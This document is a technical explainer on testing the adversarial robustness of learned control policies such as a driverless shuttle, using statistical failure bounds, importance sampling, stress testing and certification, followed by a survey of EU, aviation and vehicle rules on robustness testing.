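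Measuring how well attacks transfer between policies requires a table that includes every policy as both source and victim, with some pairs trained by the same algorithm. The example below uses invented numbers to show the percentage of clean return that each victim loses.

| Attack computed on | DQN 1 | DQN 2 | PPO 1 | PPO 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN 1 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| DQN 2 | 55 | 60 | 35 | 10 |
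| PPO 1 | 40 | 30 | 70 | 15 |
| PPO 2 | 35 | 30 | 45 | 20 |
| Nothing (random noise) | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Transferred attacks do little damage to PPO 2, but so do direct ones. To separate poor transfer from a robust victim, the evaluator can divide the damage from the transferred attack by the damage from the direct one:

transfer ratio = (C_j − R_ij) / (C_j − R_jj)

C_j is victim j's clean return, and R_ij is its return under an attack computed on policy i. The attack from PPO 1 has a ratio of 15/20 = 0.75 on PPO 2, so it transfers well even though PPO 2 is hard to damage. A ratio above 1 suggests that the direct attack is too weak. The random-noise row shows how much damage an attacker can do without knowing any policy. When direct attacks do hardly any damage, the ratio is mostly random variation and the evaluator should leave it out.

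The last step is to find out how much of the variation lies between algorithms and how much lies between policies from the same algorithm. With k policies per algorithm,

σ²_between ≈ Var(algorithm averages) − σ²_within / k

σ²_within is the variance among policies trained with the same algorithm, averaged over the algorithms. The subtraction is necessary because the algorithm averages would differ somewhat by luck even if the algorithms were equally good.

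Suppose an evaluator attacks five policies from each of three algorithms, and the policies lose an average of 52%, 46% and 43% of their return. Policies from the same algorithm have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. The variance of the three averages is 21, but chance differences among policies from the same algorithm would alone produce a variance of about 169/5 = 34. The estimate of σ²_between, the variance between algorithms, is therefore about 21 − 34 = −13, which the evaluator should treat as zero. The algorithm with the 52% average loss may be no more vulnerable than the others.

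A rough rule for the number of policies needed per algorithm is 16(σ/d)², where σ is the standard deviation between policies and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. With σ = 13, detecting a 20-point difference takes about 7 policies per algorithm, and detecting a 9-point difference takes about 33.

Evaluators then have to repeat the whole comparison on several tasks, since results like those for PPO on Hopper and HalfCheetah may mean that no overall ranking exists. This much work makes sense mainly for researchers and for developers choosing a training method. An operator who already has a finished policy would do better to use the same computing time to attack that policy.

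## What can be claimed when no attack succeeds

When every attack in an evaluation fails, the evaluator knows only that those attacks failed. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Adaptive Stress Testing* when they tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Their search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 simulated encounters. For the other 82, they could not tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed it.

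Failed attacks limit the probability of a successful attack only if real attackers choose their methods at random from the same list the evaluation used. Under that assumption, if 2,328 attackers all fail, the chance of a successful attack is below about one in a thousand. This estimate does not cover attackers who use a new method.

To claim more, the evaluator can estimate how often the policy fails under stated operating conditions when not under attack, or look for a certificate.

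### Zero failures in n trials

Suppose the policy fails with probability p in each episode, and the episodes are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0. The upper limit is therefore about

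p = 3/n

To show a failure rate below one in a million, the evaluator needs about three million episodes without a failure. At 100 seconds per episode, the shuttle would have to drive non-stop for nine and a half years. If it crashed once, the upper limit on its failure rate would rise to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of episodes, and the evaluator would need 4.7 million episodes in total.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car company that considers one at-fault accident worse than the loss of 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the 3/n rule, the company would need 300 million miles without an at-fault accident to show that its car is worth deploying.

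The rule assumes that the policy stays the same, so strictly speaking a software update restarts the count. It also assumes that the test episodes come from the same mix of conditions as real operation, but an attacker would change that mix.

### Making failures more common in the test

*Importance sampling* needs fewer episodes because the evaluator makes dangerous conditions more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. Let x be the conditions of an episode, such as the weather and the movements of other vehicles. P(x) is the probability of those conditions in real operation, and Q(x) is their probability in the test. If c_i is 1 when episode i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, the estimated crash rate is

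p̂ = (1/n) Σ_i c_i · P(x_i)/Q(x_i)

The ratio P/Q is the *weight* of the episode. An episode whose conditions are ten times as common in the test as in reality gets a weight of 0.1. With this weighting, the formula gives the right answer on average.

The shuttle crashes in 1 of 10,000 ordinary episodes. Suppose all of these crashes happen after the truck brakes hard, which it does in 1 of 1,000 episodes, and the shuttle crashes in a tenth of those. The evaluator makes the truck brake hard in half of the test episodes, so each episode with hard braking has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. A test of 1,000 episodes will produce about 50 crashes, and the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Its standard error is about 14% of the true rate. Random testing would need about 526,000 episodes to be as precise.

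The variance of the estimate depends on Q through the sum of P(x)²f(x)/Q(x) over all conditions x, where f(x) is the probability that the policy fails under x. This sum is smallest when Q(x) is proportional to P(x)√f(x), so the ratio Q(x)/P(x) should be twice as large for conditions with a 4% chance of failure as for conditions with a 1% chance. However, the evaluator does not know f, and f is hard to learn for a reliable policy because such a policy rarely fails.

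### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

Uesato and colleagues solved this by using failures from earlier in training, because a half-trained agent fails much more often than the finished one, and often in similar situations. They trained a network to predict failure from the starting conditions, the stage of training, and the amount of random exploration. The data came from the agent's own training run, so they needed no extra episodes.

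The predictions do not have to be accurate in absolute terms. If the network overestimates every failure probability by the same factor, the ranking of conditions and the best Q stay the same.

The method was tested on two tasks. In one, an agent drove around randomly generated tracks in a racing simulator, and touching a wall counted as a failure. In the other, a simulated humanoid started in a randomly chosen standing pose and had to stay upright. To find a failure, the program drew 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. It used importance sampling to estimate the failure rate.

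| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the failure rate, importance sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. In the last two, the estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

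Random testing would take about 330,000 episodes, more than the agent's whole training run, to have a 95% chance of seeing the humanoid fall at least once. Random testing would take 77 hours on average to find one fall, while the guided search takes 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

The savings were smaller for estimating the failure rate (factors of about 15 and 34) than for finding a single failure (198 and 3,100). This is because an estimate has to include every weakness, not just the first one a search finds.

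The team also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at different points in training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those. Using importance sampling, the team chose a version that was more than three times as reliable. The versions did not improve steadily, so deploying the last one would have been a mistake.

These results are credible because Uesato and colleagues measured the true failure rates separately, using 5 million ordinary driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones. Evaluators of real systems usually cannot do this. The team acknowledges that the method is insufficient if the finished agent's failures look nothing like those of weaker versions. This could happen if the policy has a backdoor or learned a bad habit late in training.

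### Searching for the most likely failure

*Adaptive stress testing* trains an adversary to find the most probable route to a failure. Some failure is almost always possible in traffic, so Lee and colleagues favour likely ones by rewarding the adversary at each step with the log probability of the disturbance it chooses. These rewards add up to the log probability of the whole sequence. At the end, the adversary gets a bonus if the aircraft collided, or otherwise a penalty equal to the closest distance between them.

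For ACAS X, the disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres. In several of the collisions the search found, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first warning. In others, a pilot first moved against the instruction, which pilots do not normally do. The team also built a version of the search that runs two systems side by side and looks for cases where only the new one fails. An operator could use this version to compare a retrained policy with its predecessor.

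In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried the method on a commercial truck planner from Torc Robotics. The planner is not a learned policy, but the test treats it as a black box and would work the same way on a learned policy. A car cut in front of the truck while the adversary added errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 runs with random errors, but it crashed in 94.6% of 300 runs with the trained adversary.

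That 94.6% is the adversary's success rate, not an estimate of how often the planner would crash on the road. The adversary's errors were far less likely than typical random ones, and nearly all the crashes followed one pattern. A second method, which trains a diffusion model to generate dangerous errors, caused only nine crashes in 300 runs, but the errors behind them were about as likely as those in random testing. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the car. The other five were the planner's fault, and are probably the most useful results in the study.

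*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) used such a model at a simulated crossroads with one other vehicle. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) proves that this kind of guided generation is a form of importance sampling, which connects it to the reweighting formula. Guided generation raises the share of failures as long as a learned score ranks dangerous scenarios above safe ones reasonably well.

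### Accelerated testing of automated vehicles

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) achieved the largest reduction in testing in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They built simulated traffic from recordings of real driving, then trained the surrounding vehicles to make a dangerous move occasionally, such as cutting in front of the tested car.

Because an episode has many steps, its weight is a product:

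W = Π_t P(u_t|s_t)/Q(u_t|s_t)

where u_t is what the other vehicles do in situation s_t. If each ratio typically differed from 1 by about 10%, after 400 steps the weight would typically be off by a factor of about 7 in either direction, and a few episodes with huge weights would dominate the estimate. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* identifies this as a reason why importance sampling can become very inefficient in complex traffic. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, had already found that changing the traffic's behaviour only occasionally was enough. Wherever the vehicles drive normally, the ratio is exactly 1.

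The 2023 method applies the same idea to training. The network learns only from steps at which a crash is at least close to possible, which meant discarding 99.78% of steps in the basic highway test.

In that test, the car crashed 1.58 times per 10 million ordinary 400-metre drives. In the trained traffic it crashed about 3 times per 1,000 drives, so each of those crashes counted, on average, as about 1/20,000 of a crash in the estimate. Estimating the rate to within 30% at 90% confidence took about 91,000 drives instead of 190 million. These counts do not include the simulation used to train the traffic.

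The team then tested a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual vehicles that its software treated as real. They reached the same precision after 156 drives on one track and 117 on the other, while ordinary traffic would have required more than 20 million on each.

Companies already use related methods. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that includes practitioners' views, describes *subset simulation*, which breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. Suppose the shuttle comes within 5 metres of the truck in a tenth of episodes, within 3 metres in a tenth of those, and so on through six levels to a crash. The crash rate is then one in a million, and 1,000 simulations per level might be enough to estimate it. The method requires a graded measure of danger, such as distance. The practitioners said the main difficulty is the number of variables needed to describe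 realistic traffic.

*Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses far fewer tests, selecting 118 cases from 55,920 recorded segments of normal driving and 90 crashes. It chooses cases that cover unusual situations, then weights them to match ordinary driving. It uses the results to compare a system's crash risk with that of human drivers.

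If the 118 cases were a simple random sample, passing all of them would show only that the failure rate was below about 2.5%. Any stronger claim requires assuming that a system that passes one case would also pass similar ones. That may be reasonable for a conventional controller, but the shuttle fails only in a narrow range of distances, so it could pass one case and fail a similar one. The pool also consists of crashes by human drivers, and a learned policy may fail where people do not.

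### When the test misses a failure region

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average only if Q(x) is above zero wherever a failure is possible. Even when this condition holds, the estimate can be far off in practice.

Suppose the shuttle also crashes in a fifth of episodes with thick fog, which occurs in 1 of 1,000 real episodes. This raises its true crash rate from 1 to 3 in 10,000. The evaluator believes fog is harmless and includes it in an average of only 1 in 100,000 test episodes, giving each foggy episode a weight of 100 to correct for the difference. A test of 1,000 episodes has a 99% chance of containing no fog, and would then give an estimate of about 1 in 10,000. If one foggy episode appears and ends in a crash, the estimate jumps to about 10%. Nearly every test would therefore underestimate the crash rate, even though the average over many tests would be correct.

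The usual warning signs would not help. The standard error comes from the same episodes, so it would look small. The weights should average 1, but leaving out fog lowers their average by only 0.001. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) offers guarantees on the estimate for a limited number of samples. This improves on intervals that are reliable only for large samples, but no formula can account for a region the test never covers.

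Feng and colleagues encountered a version of this problem. When they trained the traffic on data from its own latest behaviour, the crash rate rose steadily during training, which seemed to show progress, but the resulting test underestimated the car's crash rate. Collecting the data with a fixed policy corrected this. They could detect the error only because they had also run more than 200 million ordinary drives.

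Drawing some episodes, say 10%, from ordinary conditions caps every importance weight at 10, which limits how much a single crash can distort the estimate. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random testing alongside importance sampling and using the random-testing estimate if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the work, but it helps only when failures are common enough for random testing to find them.

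Another protection is to check the search on a problem small enough to test completely. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes a search that starts with extreme settings, such as the highest reversing speed, and then looks for failures in between. To check it, the researchers also ran all 1,152 combinations on their grid. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of settings, so this check is practical only for small problems. Even a full grid can miss failures between its points.

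### Proving that one action will not change

A certificate avoids the problem of missed regions because it covers every permitted attack at once. The simplest method is *interval bounds*. Instead of feeding the network one observation, the evaluator feeds it a range for each input, from the true value minus ε to the true value plus ε, and calculates the range of every unit in turn. For a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds b, a range with centre c and half-width r becomes

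c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| means that all the weights are made positive. If the lowest possible score for braking is still above the highest possible score for accelerating, no attack within the budget can make the shuttle accelerate at that step.

In the earlier FGSM example, braking led by 0.6. With a budget of 0.4 on both readings, the lead can fall by at most 0.56, so the shuttle will still brake. With a budget of 0.5, no such proof is possible, because FGSM made the shuttle accelerate.

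This example is linear, so the bounds are exact, but in a real network they are usually too wide. Suppose two hidden units both equal the radar reading, which lies between 1 and 2, and the output is their difference. The true output is always 0, but interval bounds give a range from −1 to 1 because they ignore that both units depend on the same reading. A failed proof therefore does not show that an attack exists. More precise methods keep track of such connections but need more computation. An exact solver may have to try each undecided unit both on and off, and 30 such units have about a billion combinations.

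Smoothing is an alternative that does not require looking inside the network. CROP, a set of certification methods that Wu and colleagues published in 2021, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the observation and averages the policy's value estimates over many draws. An attacker who can shift the observation only slightly compared with σ cannot change these averages much. If all values lie between V_min and V_max, and v₁ and v₂ are the best and second-best averages rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the chosen action cannot change under any L2 shift smaller than

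R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(v₁) − Φ⁻¹(v₂)]

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For the shuttle, discounted values run from −200 to 20. If braking averages 15 and accelerating averages −90, then v₁ is 0.977, v₂ is 0.5, and R equals σ. With radar noise of σ = 0.2 metres, no attack smaller than 0.2 metres can stop the shuttle from braking at that step. The guarantee applies only if the shuttle uses the averaged policy.

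### Why the bounds loosen over an episode

A certificate for single actions gives little information about the return unless it covers nearly all actions. The certificate for the SA-DQN policy in BankHeist covered more than 98% of actions. If 2% remain uncertified, an attack might change the action at 20 steps in a 1,000-step episode. Once an action changes, the policy may reach states that the evaluator never checked.

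CROP can deal with this by simulating, at each step, every action that the certificate cannot rule out. The lowest return across all branches is a guaranteed minimum. Two possible actions at each of 20 steps already produce more than a million branches. The method also needs a simulator that always gives the same result for the same action in the same state.

With continuous actions, almost any attack changes the action slightly, so the evaluator has to bound the error's growth. Suppose each step adds up to 1 centimetre of position error and can enlarge the existing error by 10%. After 50 steps, the bound is 11.6 metres. The true error may be much smaller because the policy keeps correcting itself, but a proof that uses only these two figures cannot account for that.

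Policy smoothing, which Kumar, Levine and Feizi proposed in 2021, bounds the return without following each step. The evaluator adds Gaussian noise to every observation, runs many episodes with no attacker, and finds the probability p that the return stays above an acceptable level. If the attacker's changes over the entire episode have a combined L2 size of at most B, the probability under attack is at least

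Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the reverse of Φ⁻¹. The bound holds even if the attacker chooses each change after seeing everything that has happened so far.

If an attacker changes one reading by ε at each of T steps, then B = ε√T. The table is for changes of 2 centimetres per step, noise with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, and a policy that succeeds in 99% of episodes with noise but no attack.

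| Steps in the episode | B/σ | Guaranteed success rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 91% |
| 400 | 2 | 63% |
| 900 | 3 | 25% |
| 1,600 | 4 | 5% |

These figures are generous to long episodes, since a policy would probably succeed less often over 1,600 noisy steps than over 100.

The half-metre attack on the shuttle is far outside this guarantee. If the attacker can shift all 100 readings by half a metre, B is 5 metres. To guarantee a 90% success rate, the shuttle would then have to succeed 99% of the time with about 4.8 metres of noise added to its radar readings. That is hardly possible when it has to keep a gap of around 12 metres. If the attacker can falsify only one reading, half a metre of noise is enough for a 91% guarantee.

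Policy smoothing also depends on the 3/n rule, because the evaluator must estimate p from episodes. About 300 noisy episodes without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that p is at least 99%. To guarantee a failure rate below one in a million under an attack with B/σ = 1, the evaluator would need about 680 million such episodes.

Some proofs cover complete missions, but for much simpler models. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ain, Kole and colleagues check a drone's mission against every permitted arrangement of obstacles, no-fly zones and altitude limits. If a solver finds an arrangement that would make the mission fail, it produces the full scenario. If it proves that none exists, the mission is safe within the model. The model describes the drone's movement and battery with simple rules and contains no neural network. Replacing those rules with a large learned policy would bring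 back the difficulties described above.

### The gap between the simulator and reality

An interval bound on one action depends only on the network and the observation, so simulator errors do not affect it. Any claim about crashes or returns also depends on how the environment responds, so it relies on a model of the environment.

A failure rate is close to meaningless unless it is reported with the operating conditions behind it. Lee and colleagues reproduce results for one version of ACAS X on three sets of simulated encounters. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 0.00017 on the first, 0.00036 on the second and 0.019 on the third. The highest figure was more than 100 times the lowest, although the software was the same.

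That comparison measures the gap between models. The gap between a model and reality is much harder to measure for rare failures, because checking a simulated rate of one in a million would take millions of real episodes. The test-track experiments by Feng and colleagues removed part of this gap by using a real car, but the traffic was still virtual. Their study mainly covered moving objects and road geometry, two of the six layers in a standard description of driving scenarios, and left out others such as weather.

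Warner and colleagues model the worst sensor noise a specification would allow instead of measuring real noise. They argue that any sensor meeting the specification should be at least as safe as the modeled one. This is reasonable if real errors resemble the simulated ones, but a small error that is always in the same direction might be more dangerous than larger random errors. Simplifying the system under test is also risky. In the same tests, a standard textbook model of a driver crashed in 40.1% of runs, while the commercial planner never crashed.

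Conditions missing from the simulator can easily add more risk than the evaluator measured. Suppose the simulator omits an event that occurs in 1 of 100 real episodes, such as the unresponsive wheel on the satellite, and the policy fails in 1 of 1,000 of those episodes. This causes one failure per 100,000 episodes, ten times the limit calculated from three million simulations without a failure. Another three million failure-free simulations would halve that limit but leave the real failure rate unchanged. The evaluator would learn more by comparing the simulator with recordings from the real system, starting with what occurs often enough to measure, such as sensor errors, braking distances and near misses.

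## What existing rules and standards require

Several of the main laws and standards for vehicles, aircraft, machines and infrastructure include a general requirement to protect against attackers, but none specifies which attacks to run against a learned policy or sets a minimum return the policy must keep under attack. As of October 2026, many of the documents meant to add the technical detail are still drafts, and the most advanced aviation drafts do not yet cover reinforcement learning.

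Laws, technical standards and proposals differ in legal force. A law binds the companies it covers from the date it applies. A technical standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. A proposal is not binding, but it often shows a company what evidence a regulator will want later.

### Which policies the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act is the broadest binding law that mentions adversarial attacks. Its strictest duties fall on the *provider* of a *high-risk* system, roughly the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The Act defines AI systems by what they do rather than how they learned, so it covers learned policies without singling them out.

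A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, which include safety components in electricity supply and road traffic management. Annex I lists the product laws in two sections. The Act's technical requirements apply directly to products in Section A, such as medical devices. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, EU bodies have to write equivalent requirements into each sector's law instead. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

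Many of the policies that evaluators are likely to test are therefore outside the Act's direct reach.

| Policy | How the Act's robustness requirements reach it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in a power grid | Directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component in a medical device | Directly, unless device law already gives equal protection | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component in a factory robot | Through additions to the Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
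| Aircraft or road car | Through later aviation or vehicle rules | Not fixed |
| Purely military system | Excluded | None |

The driverless shuttle would probably count as machinery, since it runs on a private road.

The grid entry depends on the definition of *safety component*, which the July 2026 amendment changed. The term now covers a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. According to the amendment's preamble, a system intended solely to optimise performance has no safety function. A policy that reroutes power only to save money would therefore not meet the first part of the definition, but it would seem to meet the second if a bad decision could cause a dangerous blackout.

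The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also clarified a grace period for existing designs. A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can keep selling that design without meeting the new requirements until it makes a significant change. The preamble does not specify whether retraining a policy counts as a significant change, which matters to providers that retrain regularly.

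From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require a machine's control system to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazard, where appropriate to the circumstances and risks. Manufacturers of learned robot controllers therefore cannot wait until 2028 to consider attacks.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Article 15(5) covers attacks, in which third parties try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Protective measures must include, "where appropriate", measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, and adversarial examples, which the article describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

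This division resembles the one in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) between changes in output caused by an adversary and those caused by natural changes in the data. A worn radar would fall under paragraph 4 and a falsified radar reading under paragraph 5, so a provider needs evidence on both.

Some attacks on policies fit the wording less well. The truck driver who slows down until the gap is 12 metres has not broken into anything, and every radar reading is accurate. Article 15 can reasonably be read to cover him because he has created an input designed to cause a mistake, but a provider could argue that driving slowly does not make someone an "unauthorised" third party. The article also mentions attacks on the training data set and on pre-trained components, but not on simulators. A reinforcement learning policy may generate all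 its training data by acting in a simulator that someone else supplied. Tampering with that simulator should count as data poisoning, since its output becomes the training data.

Article 15 also has a rule about feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect its later inputs. The rule applies only to systems that keep learning after they go on sale, so it does not cover a policy that the provider has frozen, even though every policy affects its own later observations.

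Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical threshold or specific test. Its second paragraph leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods whose development the Commission is to encourage. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds chosen beforehand to suit the intended purpose. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested. A provider could therefore run one FGSM attack against a grid policy, or 2,000 tuned attackers, and present either as its test. The second would be far better evidence, but these articles don't specify how extensively a provider must search for successful attacks.

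Most providers of systems listed in Annex III, including those for power grids, assess their own compliance. They need no outside evaluator before putting the system into service, although an authority can investigate later.

Nolte and colleagues find shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity, and intend their analysis to help the people writing standards and benchmarks. In *On The Definition Of Robustness And Resilience Of AI Agents For Real-time Congestion Management*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) criticize the Act more specifically for defining requirements without giving detailed methods for assessing them. They propose a method for reinforcement learning agents that relieve overloaded power lines. In a simulated grid called Grid2Op, "perturbation agents" carry out observation attacks, which alter what the policy observes but not the true state of the grid.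 The same framework also tests the policy against natural disturbances. No regulator requires this method, but it is one of the few attempts to connect the Act to tests of a learned policy.

### The European standards for the AI Act

*Harmonised standards* are supposed to supply the missing detail. These are European standards that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal as supporting a law. They are voluntary, but authorities must presume that a provider who follows one meets the legal requirements it covers, so providers have a strong reason to use them instead of their own methods.

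CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing the standards through a joint committee. The work fell so far behind that they adopted exceptional measures in October 2025. Under these measures, described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025), a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the aim of making the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

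CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* announced that EN 18286, the first standard to support the Act, was approved in June 2026. It covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to control its development work. A provider could follow these procedures carefully and still run a weak attack. CEN's catalogue entry (2026) listed the standard as not harmonised at the time of approval, so it did not yet carry the legal presumption.

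Two other drafts matter more to an evaluator. The first, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (prEN 18282, 2026), went to national standards bodies for comment in May 2026 and is the natural place for tests of deliberate attacks. The second belongs to a series called the AI trustworthiness framework. DIN, the German standards institute, lists Part 2 of the series as "Accuracy and robustness", with a German edition of the draft dated January 2027, but the accompanying abstract describes a document about transparency. StandICT.eu, a project that supports European standards work, lists accuracy separately as Part 4. The committee appears to have rearranged the series, so a company should check which part now covers robustness before planning around it.

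None of these drafts is specific to reinforcement learning. According to a government fact sheet on Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, the committee has published 18 standards and related documents and is developing another 35, so more specific guidance may come.

### General standards for testing neural networks

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on the robustness of neural networks. The first part, a 2021 technical report, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. The second part, published in 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness properties, according to CEN-CENELEC's entry for the proposed European adoption, *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*.

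This is relevant to learned policies because a policy is usually a neural network, whichever algorithm trained it. But the evaluator still has to decide what to prove. Proving that the shuttle will brake at one moment is much easier than proving that it will finish an episode without a crash, and both could be described as robustness results. A vendor's claim to have followed the standard is therefore of little use unless it also states the property proved, the attack budget and the share of observations that the proof covered.

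NIST, the US standards institute, published *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* in 2025. The report classifies attacks by whether they occur during training or after deployment, and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It is voluntary, and it defines common terms but sets no test procedure or pass mark. An evaluator can use it to check a threat statement for obvious omissions.

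The taxonomy only partly fits learned policies. It mentions reinforcement learning as one way to train a model, but it describes evasion attacks mainly as changing a classification. A change in a policy's action can be harmless, and a series of actions that each look reasonable can cause serious harm, as at the shuttle's junction. Someone who used only the taxonomy could easily overlook adversarial opponents and the timing of attacks.

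### Aviation

EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, requires makers of large aeroplanes to protect systems from deliberate electronic interference that could affect safety. It also expects catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Both rules apply to any aircraft system, including a learned one, but the failure rate covers only failures that occur by chance, so it sets no threshold for failures caused by an attacker.

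EASA is writing separate AI rules in stages. The terms of reference in EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* tie the work to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning in systems that assist people or work with them, and EASA plans to extend it to reinforcement learning later. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

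Reinforcement learning does appear in EASA's less formal guidance. In June 2026 the agency released a proposed third issue of its concept paper on AI. According to the announcement (EASA, 2026), this issue adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", which includes operations where the human user is remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. The paper is a consultation draft, so a company that follows it now is preparing for future rules rather than complying with current ones.

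*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026), which the agency presented to Asia-Pacific regulators in September, gives a clearer picture of the evidence EASA has in mind. It suggests asking applicants whether their validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how they verified that the model performs well and is robust. It also lists robustness testing as part of AI assurance. An applicant could answer these questions with adversarial tests, but also with random sensor noise and a list of difficult scenarios. The suggested question about cyber threats is about detecting and managing them after deployment, when searching for weaknesses is less useful.

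The aviation industry is writing its own standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE, which produce many of the standards that aviation regulators accept, formed a joint committee in 2019. The committee's main document, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, gives guidance on developing and approving these systems. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a slide presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), listed June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists 31 December 2026.

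The same page lists a report on reinforcement learning, due in June 2027, which will identify gaps in the main standard. The main standard will therefore not give developers of learned flight controllers a complete method. The committee also plans a report on information security in AI-based systems for the end of 2026.

Recent US flight tests of collision avoidance suggest what aviation authorities ask for in practice. AVweb reports that Reliable Robotics tested a system for uncrewed aircraft under an FAA contract, first with real hardware connected to a simulator and then in scripted encounters between aircraft near a California airport. The system is built around ACAS X, the collision-avoidance software that Lee and colleagues stress-tested in simulation, and is not a deep reinforcement learning policy. Scripted encounters are repeatable and check the whole system in flight, but unlike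 Lee and colleagues' adversary, they do not search for the encounter that the system handles worst.

### Road vehicles

Cybersecurity law for cars is more developed than AI law. UN Regulation No. 155 is binding in countries that apply it, including EU countries. A manufacturer must assess the risk of cyberattack for each vehicle type and test enough to show that its protections work. The regulation does not distinguish learned driving policies from other vehicle software, and it leaves the choice of tests largely to the manufacturer and the approval authority.

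EU rules for fully automated vehicles, adopted in 2022, include a rare numerical target, suggesting that manufacturers could aim for no more than one death per 10 million hours of operation. The figure is indicative and describes overall safety on the road. A policy could meet it for years and still have a weakness that nobody had tried to exploit, like the one found in the Go program KataGo.

Two voluntary standards deal with the safety of the software itself. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers unsafe outputs caused by faults or shortcomings in AI that is used for safety-related functions in road vehicles. A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers cybersecurity engineering. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. It covers machine learning but does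 not set pass marks for performance. An evaluator can include adversarial search results in the safety case, and a reviewer can object if they are missing, but the developer chooses which attacks to run.

Dividing safety from security in this way makes it easy for a company to miss adversaries. Its safety engineers may test faults and ordinary traffic, while its security engineers look for ways into the car's network. Neither group usually tests against another driver who has learned to make the car crash through legal maneuvers.

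The UN's vehicle regulation forum has also been developing a general regulation for automated driving, with a target adoption date of June 2026. The approach combines a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and tests on tracks and roads. All three could use evidence from adversarial tests, but none depends on it.

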